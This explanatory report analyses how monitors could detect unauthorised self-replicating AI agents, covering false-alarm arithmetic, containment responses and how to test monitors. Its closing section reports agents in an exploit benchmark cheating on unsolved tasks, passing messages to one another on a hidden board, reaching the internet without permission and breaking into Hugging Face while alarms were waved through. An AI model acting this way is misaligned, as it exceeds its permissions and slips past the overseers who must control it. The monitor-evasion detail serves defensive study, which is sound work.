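
Raghav tested whether a second detector would help in practice. With the detectors set to halt at most one in twenty harmless conversations, the classifier alone caught 10 of the 38 leaking conversations. The best pairing, which also required a text-based detector to agree, caught 9. Both detectors worked from the same input, and Raghav recommends giving the second check to a reviewer with different information.

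A second look at the same information can still help if the first was deliberately crude. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that approves or blocks the actions of the company's programming agent. The first stage decides quickly and blocks when in doubt. The second reasons carefully about anything the first flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could be from about 9% to 30%.

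In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Alice's instruction to "make sure you're always available" could cause the same error in a replication monitor. Asking Alice would therefore be a good second test for BobClaw, because her answer does not depend on the server's traffic.

### Agreement, narrower searches and ranking

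A designer can also run several detectors at once and decide how many must agree. Suppose three independent detectors each find 90% of replicators and have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On the same 100 million hosts, the results are:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Detection rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 99.9% | 10.0 | 300,000 | 0.003% |
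| At least two | 97.2% | 9.7 | 300 | 3% |
| All three | 72.9% | 7.3 | 0.1 | 99% |

Requiring two of the three detectors to agree looks like the best choice, since it gives fewer false alarms and misses fewer replicators than a single detector. Requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more than a quarter of the replicators. Neither result would hold if the detectors tended to make the same mistakes.

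Some immune-inspired designs have a similar rule, modelled on the second signal that a T cell needs to activate. Kim and colleagues describe one called ADENOIDS, in which the anomaly detector starts only after another component finds clear evidence, such as a broken security rule. This should prevent many false alarms over unfamiliar but lawful software. However, the anomaly detector would also stay off as long as a quiet copy of BobClaw broke no rule that the other component could check.

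A designer can also raise the base rate by examining only high-risk hosts. Suppose 8 of the 10 replicators are among the one million recently rented servers that contact a model provider. Checking only those servers produces about 1,000 false alarms and 8 true ones. Precision rises from 0.01% to 0.8%, and 21 analysts can do the work. But the other two replicators can multiply unmonitored, and the method works only if the designer guesses correctly where most replicators will be. It is safer to keep checking every host but require stronger evidence outside the high-risk group before raising an alarm.

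Ranking is meant to put the real alarms first, since nobody will read them all. Twenty analysts can check 960 alarms a day at ten minutes each, or about 1% of the 100,000. If they choose at random, they will find a replicator about once every ten days. If a ranking places half of the true alarms in the top 1%, they will find about five a day. They will miss the true alarms ranked lower, so with a fixed staff, ranking is in effect a stricter threshold.

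Good rankings are hard to produce. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms that AI monitors had raised over agents' activity. True and false alarms often received similar scores, so no cut-off separated them. The researchers trained a separate program to rank the alarms, using a small set of activity records that people had verified as safe. When a reviewer had time for only 5% of the alarms, the program found a third more of the false ones than the best comparable method. Its overall score was 0.64, where a random order would score between about 0.4 and 0.6, so it was only modestly better than chance.

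The ranking program can be simple. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for cases where an agent claimed to have finished a task but had failed. With the same amount of human review, simple classifiers that weigh the words in a record found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best AI judge. But the classifiers had learned from labelled examples, and nobody yet has a collection of real unauthorised copies for training one.

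### What false alarms do to the people who check them

The calculations so far assume that an analyst who checks a true alarm will recognise it. Axelsson doubted this. No one had studied the question in computer security, but research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that operators would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time, even if there were few enough alarms to check them all.

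Security teams now work with much worse odds. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from a large security centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. That happens to match the one in 10,000 in the example above, but it comes from only one centre and leaves out attacks that nobody recognised.

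The survey defines alert fatigue as a state in which at least one of three measurements exceeds what a security centre can tolerate: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the false-alarm rate, or the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. Tired analysts switch off whole categories of alert, skim by severity, or trust the severity score that the tool assigns. A quiet agent on a rented server would probably get a low score. The survey covers many AI systems for reducing the load, but only a few of the studies tested them in working security centres.

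Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence about attention. The company paid 1,053 testers to do programming work with an agent that regularly asked permission to run commands. In each session, one request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic monitor blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

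Anthropic was testing its own product, and people may be less careful in a test environment than with their own files. Approving requests is also a different job from investigating alarms. Still, the decline from 17% to 5% is what we would expect from Axelsson's argument. The monitor in the main example raises ten true alarms a day. If analysts recognised only 5% of them, they would act on one every two days.

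### The precision of monitors that watch AI agents

Researchers have begun to measure how often AI monitors raise false alarms about AI agents, though they mostly test for hijacked or misbehaving agents rather than unauthorised copies. Many of the results look better than they would in use because bad cases are so common in the tests. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, checked eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. In the four settings that Yan and colleagues studied, 39% to 58% of alarms were false, and a monitor should expect a much higher share when bad cases are rare.

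Abbasi and colleagues recalculated precision assuming that attackers hijack 2% of sessions. Using two collections of agent activity, AgentDrift and AgentDojo, they tested a simple statistical detector and AlignmentCheck, a publicly released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. *StepShield* (2026) made a similar calculation for rogue agents at a base rate of 8.1%. The last column below applies the same detection and false-alarm rates to a base rate of one in 1,000.

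| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision in the study | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge (*StepShield*) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% | 1.7% |
| Pattern-based guard (*StepShield*) | 86% | 78% | 8.9% | 0.1% |
| Statistical detector on AgentDrift (Abbasi and colleagues) | 77% | 19% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3, on AgentDojo (Abbasi and colleagues) | 90% | 17% | 9.6% | 0.5% |
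| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, on AgentDojo (Abbasi and colleagues) | 88% | 3.8% | 32% | 2.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, on AgentDrift (Abbasi and colleagues) | 87% | 31% | 5.4% | 0.3% |

At the base rate of one in ten million used earlier, even the best of these monitors would be correct in about two of every million alarms. The monitors could be useful as a second test on hosts already suspected for other reasons, but not for searching the whole internet.

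The last two rows show that the same monitor performs very differently on different data. Precision also depends on the kind of harmless activity in the data. Some of the harmless sessions in AgentDrift were designed to resemble attacks. The statistical detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all lookalikes. For a replication monitor, the lookalikes would be backups, moves to new servers and copies requested by owners, all of which are common.

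A threshold chosen in one setting may not work in another. When Abbasi and colleagues tested the statistical detector on a type of work they had left out of its training, such as e-mail or programming, it flagged 50% to 72% of harmless sessions.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict an agent's misbehaviour, counts a monitor as informative if it catches at least 75% of bad cases and at least 70% of its alarms are correct, at a base rate of 8%. A monitor that caught exactly 75% would need a false-alarm rate below about 2.8% to meet the second condition. The 8% is an estimate of the share of requests to language models that are malicious, which the benchmark uses because it has no better figure. Unauthorised replicators are presumably much rarer, so a monitor could meet this minimum standard and still be useless for finding them.

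### Choosing a threshold from costs

No single level of precision is right for every monitor. An alarm is worth checking if the expected cost of ignoring it is greater than the expected cost of checking it for nothing. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is correct, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm, the rule is to check when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose an analyst takes ten minutes to check an alarm, at a cost of $10. In the main example, checking the false alarms costs $1 million a day and the monitor finds ten replicators a day, so checking every alarm is worthwhile only if each early detection saves more than about $100,000. Some alarms rest on much stronger evidence than others, so the operator should apply this rule to each alarm separately and set the threshold where the expected saving from checking the weakest alarm equals the cost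 of checking it.

*F* includes the time spent on a false alarm and any harm it does, such as shutting down a lawful server. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) calculates a break-even precision for monitors that interrupt a language model when they detect a possible error in its reasoning. In one case, more than 70% of the interruptions could be unjustified and the monitor would still improve the model's results. Needless interruptions often disrupted the reasoning of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, so at least 56% to 59% of interruptions had to be justified for the monitor to break even.

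For most intrusions, a designer might treat *M* as fixed. A missed replicator costs more the longer it runs, because there are more copies to remove. Suppose that removing each copy costs $1,000, and that a replicator the monitor misses today will certainly set off tomorrow's check:

| Doubling time | Extra copies after one day | Cost of the miss | Lowest probability worth checking |
|---|---|---|---|
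| 3 hours | 255 | $255,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 1 day | 1 | $1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 30 days | 0.02 | $23 | 30% |

An alarm with a one in 10,000 chance of being correct is worth checking in the first case but not in the other two.

The last row depends heavily on the assumption about tomorrow. If the monitor misses the slow replicator because of a permanent blind spot, it will miss it every day. After 360 days there would be 4,096 copies, and removing them would cost about $4 million. An alarm would then be worth ten minutes if it had a one in 400,000 chance of preventing that. A designer therefore needs to know whether a monitor's misses are due to chance or to a consistent failure to recognise certain replicators.

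Growth also raises the base rate. If the 10 infected hosts became 1,000, the same monitor would raise 990 true alarms a day, and its precision would rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Waiting for more evidence makes the alarms more trustworthy but the clean-up more expensive, so it makes sense only if the replicator is slow. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies of this kind for ordinary intruders, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless.

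An operator can partly avoid this dilemma with two thresholds, as Raghav suggests for AI agents. An action that crosses the low threshold goes to a reviewer, so a false alarm does little harm, and one that crosses a much higher threshold halts the agent. Since Raghav's halting threshold caught only about a quarter of the leaking conversations, reviewers would have to do most of the detection.

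## Responding to an alarm without harming lawful systems

While a reviewer checks an alarm, the replicator keeps copying itself. If its population doubles every three hours, 500 copies of BobClaw found in the evening would become 8,000 by the time somebody came in to work twelve hours later. A monitor that acts without waiting for review avoids this delay, but it also acts on false alarms.

### How fast containment has to be

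The case for automatic action comes largely from the Slammer worm, which spread in January 2003 through a fault in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that it doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000, roughly the number Slammer reached, in under two and a half minutes. But the worm slowed itself down by clogging the networks it used, so it took about ten minutes to infect 90% of the vulnerable machines.

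*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. This was quick by ordinary standards, but Slammer had already infected nearly all the vulnerable machines, so the blocking relieved congestion and protected almost none of them. Blocking was unusually safe in this case because Slammer used a port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that carried little else of importance. If it had used the port for web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm, which carried no destructive code but still led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

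In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues asked how quickly any system would have to act to contain a worm. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten random probes a second from each infected machine, and compared two ways of blocking it. Under address blacklisting, every computer ignores traffic from listed infected addresses, while under content filtering it ignores traffic that contains the worm's signature. The researchers wanted to be 95% certain that the worm would infect no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines within a day.

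To contain the worm, blacklisting had to act within 20 minutes of each infection, and filtering within two hours of the first. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, an infected machine takes an average of about 11,900 probes, or 20 minutes, to find a victim. If defenders blacklist it sooner, it infects fewer than one other machine on average, so the outbreak dies out. Filtering allows more time because one signature blocks every copy of the worm, including copies that nobody has found.

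To contain a worm that sent 1,000 probes a second, filtering would have to start within two minutes. Slammer averaged about 4,000 probes a second early on but had only about a fifth as many vulnerable machines to find, so it would have spread at nearly the same rate. Even a perfect filter on every computer in the world would have had to start within two or three minutes to contain it.

Real defences would not be on every computer. When three quarters of the independently run networks that make up the internet filtered traffic at their customers' borders, a worm resembling Code Red still infected over 25% of its targets. When only the 40 largest internet providers filtered traffic, it infected less than 5%, because most traffic between other networks passes through those providers. But against a worm ten times faster, even the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18%, however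 quickly they reacted, because the worm spread over the roughly 1% of routes they did not cover.

For agents that copy only their files, the large model providers are in a similar position to those large internet providers, as long as they can recognise the copies and the copies cannot switch to another model. Responders also have more time than they did with Slammer. If the population doubles every three hours, it grows by about 4% during a ten-minute check and 12% during a half-hour check, so people can take part in the decision if somebody is always on duty.

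OpenAI adopted such a procedure after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. When an AI monitor reports dangerous behaviour, the staff on duty must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

Pausing by default is sensible when staff can check nearly every alarm. But the monitor in the earlier example raised 100,000 false alarms a day. With too few analysts to clear them, pausing by default would stop almost all the lawful hosts that the monitor wrongly flagged.

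### From slowing to deleting

A milder response does less damage when the alarm is false, so a monitor can use it on weaker evidence.

| Response | Effect on a replicator | Harm if the alarm is false | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing suspicious activity | It copies itself more slowly | Delays, and sometimes a frozen program | Remove the delay |
| Isolating the machine | It cannot reach other computers | Everything the machine does for other people stops | Reconnect the machine |
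| Revoking credentials, funds or model access | It loses something it needs in order to run | The owner's lawful agents may lose access too | Issue new credentials or unfreeze the account |
| Deleting | That copy stops for good | The owner loses a program and perhaps data | Restore a backup, if there is one |

The idea of slowing a program down came from a 1998 conference of computer scientists and immunologists, according to the University of Minnesota's *Computer Homeostasis*. Homeostasis is how a body keeps its internal state steady through constant small corrections. In *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, Somayaji and Forrest (2000) argued that every anomaly detector will raise some false alarms, so the response should do little harm when the detector is wrong.

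Their system, pH (for "process homeostasis"), learned which system calls each program normally made within a few steps of one another. It then counted the unusual calls, *n*, among the program's last 128. If there were any, it delayed each further call, and with the setting used in the tests the delay was

delay = 0.04 seconds × 2<sup>n</sup>

One unusual call delays the program by 0.08 seconds per call, which a user would hardly notice. With ten unusual calls, the delay rises to 41 seconds per call, which for most purposes stops the program.

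The researchers tested pH against three attacks. One worked through an e-mail program and produced so many unusual calls that the delays lasted at least two hours, which effectively stopped it. The other two targeted a remote-login program and produced only a few unusual calls, so the attacker still got in, though the connection was slow. A stricter rule, which prevented a program that had behaved oddly from starting another program, stopped both remote-login attacks but had no effect on the e-mail attack.

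Monitoring every program added only about 4% to the time of a large programming job. False alarms were a bigger problem. pH slowed desktop clocks and battery monitors, which was only a nuisance, but when it delayed the program that controls the display, it could freeze the user's whole session. Even a mild response can evidently do serious harm when everything else depends on the program it slows. Large programs such as web browsers had the opposite problem, because their behaviour never settled into a pattern and so pH never delayed them. The framework that runs BobClaw is at least as varied, so pH would probably not have delayed it either.

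Williamson, in *Throttling Viruses*, applied delays to network connections. An ordinary computer mostly contacts machines it has contacted recently, while a worm contacts as many new ones as it can. Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, turned this observation into a working program:

1. Connections to the five most recently contacted machines go through at once.
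2. Connections to any other machine join a queue, from which the throttle releases one destination a second.
3. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all new connections.

The throttle releases one connection to a new machine each second, so a worm that tries 20 a second lengthens the queue by 19 a second and should fill it in a little over five seconds. The measured time was 5.44 seconds. The throttle stopped the Nimda worm in a quarter of a second, after one connection. A version for the type of traffic Slammer uses stopped Slammer in 0.02 seconds, before any connection got out.

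These are excellent results for a single machine, but a throttle restrains only the machine that runs it. Without throttles, Nimda infected all 16 machines on a test network in just over 20 minutes. Throttling a quarter or half of the machines did not slow it. With three quarters throttled, it infected about half the machines in the same time and had not reached them all after 70 minutes. It failed to spread only when every machine had a throttle. Because a throttle mostly protects other people's machines, owners have little incentive to install one.

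The throttle seems to have caused lawful users little trouble. Researchers who ran it on their own machines reported no problems, and in simulations with recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's network, it flagged none of the lawful traffic as a worm. Moore and colleagues thought that Williamson's original design could slow a worm up to tenfold if every computer had it, but pointed out that growth would still be exponential. Slower growth is still valuable because it gives people time to check. At a tenth of its speed, a population that had doubled every three hours would double every 30 hours.

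BobClaw needs only one new connection to reach a rented server, so a connection throttle would not affect it. A hosting company could apply the same principle to servers by letting each account start one new server a day and holding any others for approval. Even if every copy of BobClaw opened its own account with that company, the population there could at most double each day. Alice's existing agent would keep working in the meantime. Businesses that start hundreds of servers a day would need much higher limits, and a copy on one of their accounts could use those limits too.

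Isolation and revocation are more disruptive, so it matters how much they cut off. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft business that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. If the alarm is false, halting one request delays an employee by a few minutes, while halting the company's account also stops all her colleagues' agents. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but a copy that uses none of the credentials MuleSoft controls would presumably keep running.

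Revocation can also stop the lawful agent. If an unauthorised copy uses the same key as the original BobClaw, cancelling the key stops both. Freezing Alice's bank card prevents the copy from paying for its server, but it also prevents Alice from buying groceries. The bank can unfreeze the card the next day, but by then she may be too late to book a flight. An agent running its own weights on a hijacked computer needs neither the key nor the card, so the practical response is to isolate the machine.

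Deleting a copy is rarely urgent, because the hosting company can stop the server and keep its disk. The copy can then no longer act or multiply, and an investigator can still find out who authorised it. Agents that consist of text files take little storage, since a million of them at 50 kilobytes each would fit in 50 gigabytes.

### When the defence attacks the system

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update that wrongly flagged svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, as the virus W32/Wecorl.a. On computers with one version of Windows XP, the software quarantined the file and the computer shut down, according to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*. Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs* reported early estimates of 30,000 to about 60,000 affected computers. Most seem to have belonged to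 companies. One administrator who commented on DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* had about 100 machines that kept restarting.

McAfee said the update had passed its quality tests, according to eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*. McAfee's representatives told a customer that an engineer with about 15 years at the company had altered the test environment to match that of a government defence customer, and that the fault went undetected because nobody had changed it back (404 Tech Support, 2010). eWeek adds that the update affected only companies that had turned on an optional scanning feature, which was off by default.

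Quarantine is supposed to be reversible, and McAfee's repair tool looked for spare copies of the quarantined file elsewhere in Windows and put one back, according to ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix*. In an official notice, *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), US-CERT told users to install the corrected update before scanning again. But a computer that keeps restarting cannot easily download anything, and another DShield reader complained of having to visit each machine. Before a monitor quarantines a file, its designer should know whether the computer could still restore it.

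The McAfee update misidentified only one file, but that file was on every Windows computer, so a single error caused tens of thousands of failures. A false-alarm rate that counts each program once conceals this risk, since by that measure the update was nearly perfect. The usual precaution is to release an update in stages. If McAfee had sent this one to 1% of its customers first and waited an hour, it might have disabled 600 machines instead of 60,000. An hour's delay would have let a replicator with a three-hour doubling time grow by 26%, which is acceptable, but it would have made an update against Slammer useless.

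The industry has not fully learned this lesson. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The cause was a programming error, not a false alarm, but the update again went to customers worldwide at once, and staff again had to repair many machines by hand.

Monitors for AI agents do not appear to have caused anything comparable so far, probably because few of them can shut down systems outside the company that runs them. But the same mistake would be easy to make. A monitor that suspended every agent matching a signature taken from OpenClaw's standard instructions would stop every lawful installation within minutes.

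### Defences that replicate

IBM's proposed kill signal would have passed a cure between computers whose owners had installed the software. In August 2003, while the Blaster worm was spreading through a fault in Windows, somebody released a second worm that removed it without asking computer owners. This worm, Welchia (also called Nachi), entered computers through the same fault, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. It then searched for more computers to enter. Its author had programmed it to delete itself at the start of 2004.

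Welchia removed Blaster from many machines, but it searched for new ones so aggressively that its traffic overwhelmed networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. It also entered computers that had never had Blaster, and it restarted machines regardless of what they were running. No owner had agreed to any of this, so Welchia was an unauthorised replicator too. Its author could not recall it when the trouble started.

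*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers defensive replicators for a far worse emergency, in which an AI has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. Vermeer compares them with two very destructive alternatives, exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics and shutting down the internet.

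One kind, "digital vermin", would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would have to be good at breaking into systems and able to modify themselves quickly enough to survive the AI's attempts to remove them. Vermeer would prefer them to have a kill switch but treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it.

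The other kind, "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI and remove it. Vermeer doubts that such a system could be both strong enough to win and reliably under human control, since the restrictions that kept it under control might also make it lose. Its one real advantage would be computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computing power and fight other defences.

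Vermeer judges these tools more likely to work than the other two options but still highly speculative, and concludes that the priority is to prevent such a crisis. That seems right. Digital vermin look like the weaker of the two ideas. Vermeer describes both as narrow tools with little or no agency, which is hard to reconcile with programs that must evolve to survive. Most of the damage would also fall on lawful systems. If the rogue AI occupied 1% of computers and the vermin spread at random, 99 of every 100 computers they occupied would be free of the rogue AI. That might be tolerable if human survival were at stake. Releasing vermin against a quiet agent like BobClaw would be pointless as well as harmful, because BobClaw's reasoning runs on the model provider's computers.

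In 2026, a reader of *Personality Self-Replicators* pointed out that anybody can start a self-replicating agent, so defenders could easily start some of their own. The sceptical reply was that the body recognises immune cells and supplies what they need, while a defensive agent would by default have to find its own servers and money like any other agent. It would also spend part of its effort on defence, so agents that put everything into survival and copying would tend to outcompete it.

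Even a small handicap of this kind soon leaves the defenders outnumbered. Suppose the hostile agents double every three hours and the defenders, slowed by their other duties, double every three hours and 45 minutes. If they start with equal numbers, the hostile agents outnumber the defenders three to one after a day and 28 to one after three days. Another participant answered that people could supply the missing privilege by funding the defenders and cutting off the hostile agents' money and computing. This would help a good deal, but defenders must find a hostile agent before they can cut off its computing, and once they can do that they may not need a defensive agent to stop it.

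The sceptical reply also raised the risk that defensive agents could mutate into something harmful, much as immune cells can give rise to leukaemia and lymphoma. As a safeguard, it suggested that a recognised authority could sign each defensive agent's unique identifier together with the time, so that model providers and security companies could tell it from a hostile agent and leave it alone. The signature would be valid for a fixed period, after which the agent would shut itself down. A simple password would not be enough, since someone would eventually leak it. Alternatively, an agent could prove its legitimacy by showing that it was running on a security agency's own servers.

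The signature is a good idea, but the agent should not be responsible for its own shutdown. If defensive agents copy themselves with occasional errors, any copy that loses the instruction to stop will outlive the rest and leave more descendants, so natural selection favours the defect that the expiry date is meant to prevent. A model provider can enforce the date more safely by refusing requests once the signature has expired. A thief who copied a valid signature could still use it until then, but the provider would see several servers presenting an identifier that should belong to one. A shorter validity period would give the thief less time, but every defender would be disabled whenever the signing authority went offline for longer than that period.

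Selection cannot act on defenders that do not reproduce, and the writer of the reply thought that letting them reproduce was probably a bad idea. A hosting company can start as many scanning agents as it needs on its own machines and stop them when they have finished. Those agents would have the hardware owner's permission and a guaranteed supply of computing power, a privilege close to that of immune cells. They would not reach a copy on a hijacked computer elsewhere, but an agent that entered that computer without its owner's consent would be doing what Welchia did.

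## Testing a monitor before relying on it

Before a monitor gets the power to isolate machines or freeze accounts, its operator needs to know how often it is wrong. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a tool that reviews AI agents' reasoning and actions, the tool "can miss issues or flag legitimate activity". Every monitor makes both errors, and they need separate tests. A tester needs replicators known to be present to measure the detection rate, and a very large amount of ordinary activity to measure the false-alarm rate.

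### Planting test replicators

Since nobody has a collection of real unauthorised copies, testers have to make harmless ones. A test replicator should copy itself as a real one would and do nothing else. RepliBench, the set of replication tests described earlier, could supply realistic tasks. Testers should run the replicator on a network with a fixed number of machines, no outside connection, and imitations of the hosting company and the model provider. This is safer than relying on limits in the replicator's own code, which a faulty copy might ignore.

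The test network has to actually be closed, because a test replicator that got out would itself be an unauthorised replicator. In July 2026 UK AISI ran a test of hacking skills with live internet access, so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI reported that the institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the permitted scope, two of them involving OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol.

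Testers should plant several kinds of replicator and report the detection rate for each kind separately. If a monitor catches all of 80 fast worms but only 10 of 20 quiet agents like BobClaw, its overall detection rate is 90% even though it misses half the quiet agents.

Testers should also record how many copies exist when the monitor raises the alarm. A monitor that detects every replicator, but only after 10,000 copies exist, is not much use despite its perfect detection rate. With slow replicators, a single trial could take months. Testers can save time by starting separate trials with 50, 100 and 500 copies already running, but only a long trial would show whether the monitor gradually comes to treat slow growth as normal.

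### How many trials are enough

Suppose the monitor catches all 30 test replicators. If its true miss rate is *m*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* trials is (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>. With a miss rate of 10%, that chance is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%, so a monitor that misses one replicator in ten could still get a perfect score with a little luck. By convention, testers reject only those miss rates that would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. The highest miss rate they cannot reject is

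m = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a monitor has no misses in 30 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 9.5%. With no misses in 300 trials, the limit is about 1%. A single miss in 30 trials raises the limit to about 15%.

The same rule applies to false alarms, but the numbers are much larger. A monitor that searches 100 million hosts for ten replicators needs a false-alarm rate of about one in ten million, as calculated earlier. Three divided by one ten-millionth is 30 million, so the tester needs about 30 million harmless cases without an alarm. Any false alarm during the test increases the number:

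| False alarms during the test | Harmless cases needed to support a rate of 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million |
| 1 | 47 million |
| 2 | 63 million |
| 5 | 105 million |

A monitor whose true rate of false alarms is exactly one in ten million would probably fail the test in the top row. It would raise three false alarms on average in 30 million cases, with only a 5% chance of raising none. To have a 90% chance of passing, a monitor would need a true rate of about one in 300 million.

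The cases also have to be independent. A hosting company could get 30 million daily checks by monitoring 100,000 servers for 300 days, but most servers do much the same thing every day. If a server that looks harmless on the first day is bound to look harmless on the rest, the company has tested only 100,000 independent cases, which supports a false-alarm rate of about one in 33,000.

Ordinary activity may contain real replicators. If one host in ten million carries one, 30 million hosts contain about three, and a perfect monitor would raise an alarm for each. The tester has to investigate every alarm before counting it as false, and cannot count the replicators the monitor missed.

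A separate audit can help estimate how many replicators the monitor misses. Suppose that over a year the monitor finds 20 replicators and an audit finds 15, with five found by both. The monitor found five of the audit's 15, so its detection rate is about a third, and the true total is about 60. This estimate works only if the two methods are independent. If both tend to find the conspicuous replicators, they overlap too much, and the estimated detection rate is too high.

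### Test data that mislead

To avoid labelling data themselves, researchers often use data that somebody else has labelled. The best-known collections came from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which evaluated intrusion detectors in 1998 and 1999 for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Real traffic would have exposed private messages, so the laboratory generated artificial traffic resembling that of an air force base and launched attacks in it. The labels were reliable because the laboratory had launched the attacks itself, and researchers used the data for years to compare detectors.

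In 2000 John McHugh published a critique of both evaluations. His most serious objection was that the laboratory had not shown that its artificial traffic would set off false alarms as often as real traffic. A false-alarm rate measured on such data may not apply to any real network.

Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found a more specific fault in the 1999 data a few years later. Every internet packet carries a number called its time to live, which falls by one at each router. In most of the harmless traffic this number was 127 or 254, while the values 126 and 253 appeared only in attacks. This was an accident of how the laboratory had set up the simulation, so a detector that caught attacks by checking the number would fail on a real network. The harmless traffic was also too regular. Real networks constantly produce new addresses and odd values, but in this data anything new was quite likely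 to be an attack, which inflated the results of anomaly detectors.

Stibor's group compared negative selection with statistical methods on KDD Cup 1999, a dataset that reused the 1998 data. About three quarters of its records are duplicates, so a detector gets credit repeatedly for recognising the same attack. All the methods were tested on the same data, so their ranking is probably more reliable than their scores.

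A test of replication monitors could easily have a similar fault. If the tester starts every test copy of BobClaw from an account opened that week, a monitor may learn to flag new accounts and get a perfect score. The tester can fix this by also starting harmless agents from the same accounts at the same times. If the monitor flags those just as often, it has learned to recognise the accounts. Old test data is also a problem, since traffic from 1998 contains no rented cloud servers or AI agents.

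### The OpenAI agents as an unplanned test

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an unintended test of OpenAI's monitoring. It showed how long a large group of agents can act unseen, even inside a company with security staff and automatic alarms. The case is no evidence of how well monitors detect copying, because the agents did not copy themselves. OpenAI's evaluation software had started them.

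The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work alone, but found they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from the unsolved 198.

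METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details, but the investigators said it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

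The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file | Apparently nothing |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Some searched the internal network | A security tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue |
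| 4–7 July | Their traffic made the package store unavailable | Staff found that it had been compromised, rebuilt it and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | They regained internet access and set up a new message board | Apparently nothing |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut them off |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
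| 19 July | They broke into more of OpenAI's systems | A security tool raised an alarm, and staff began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the two incidents and made its role public |

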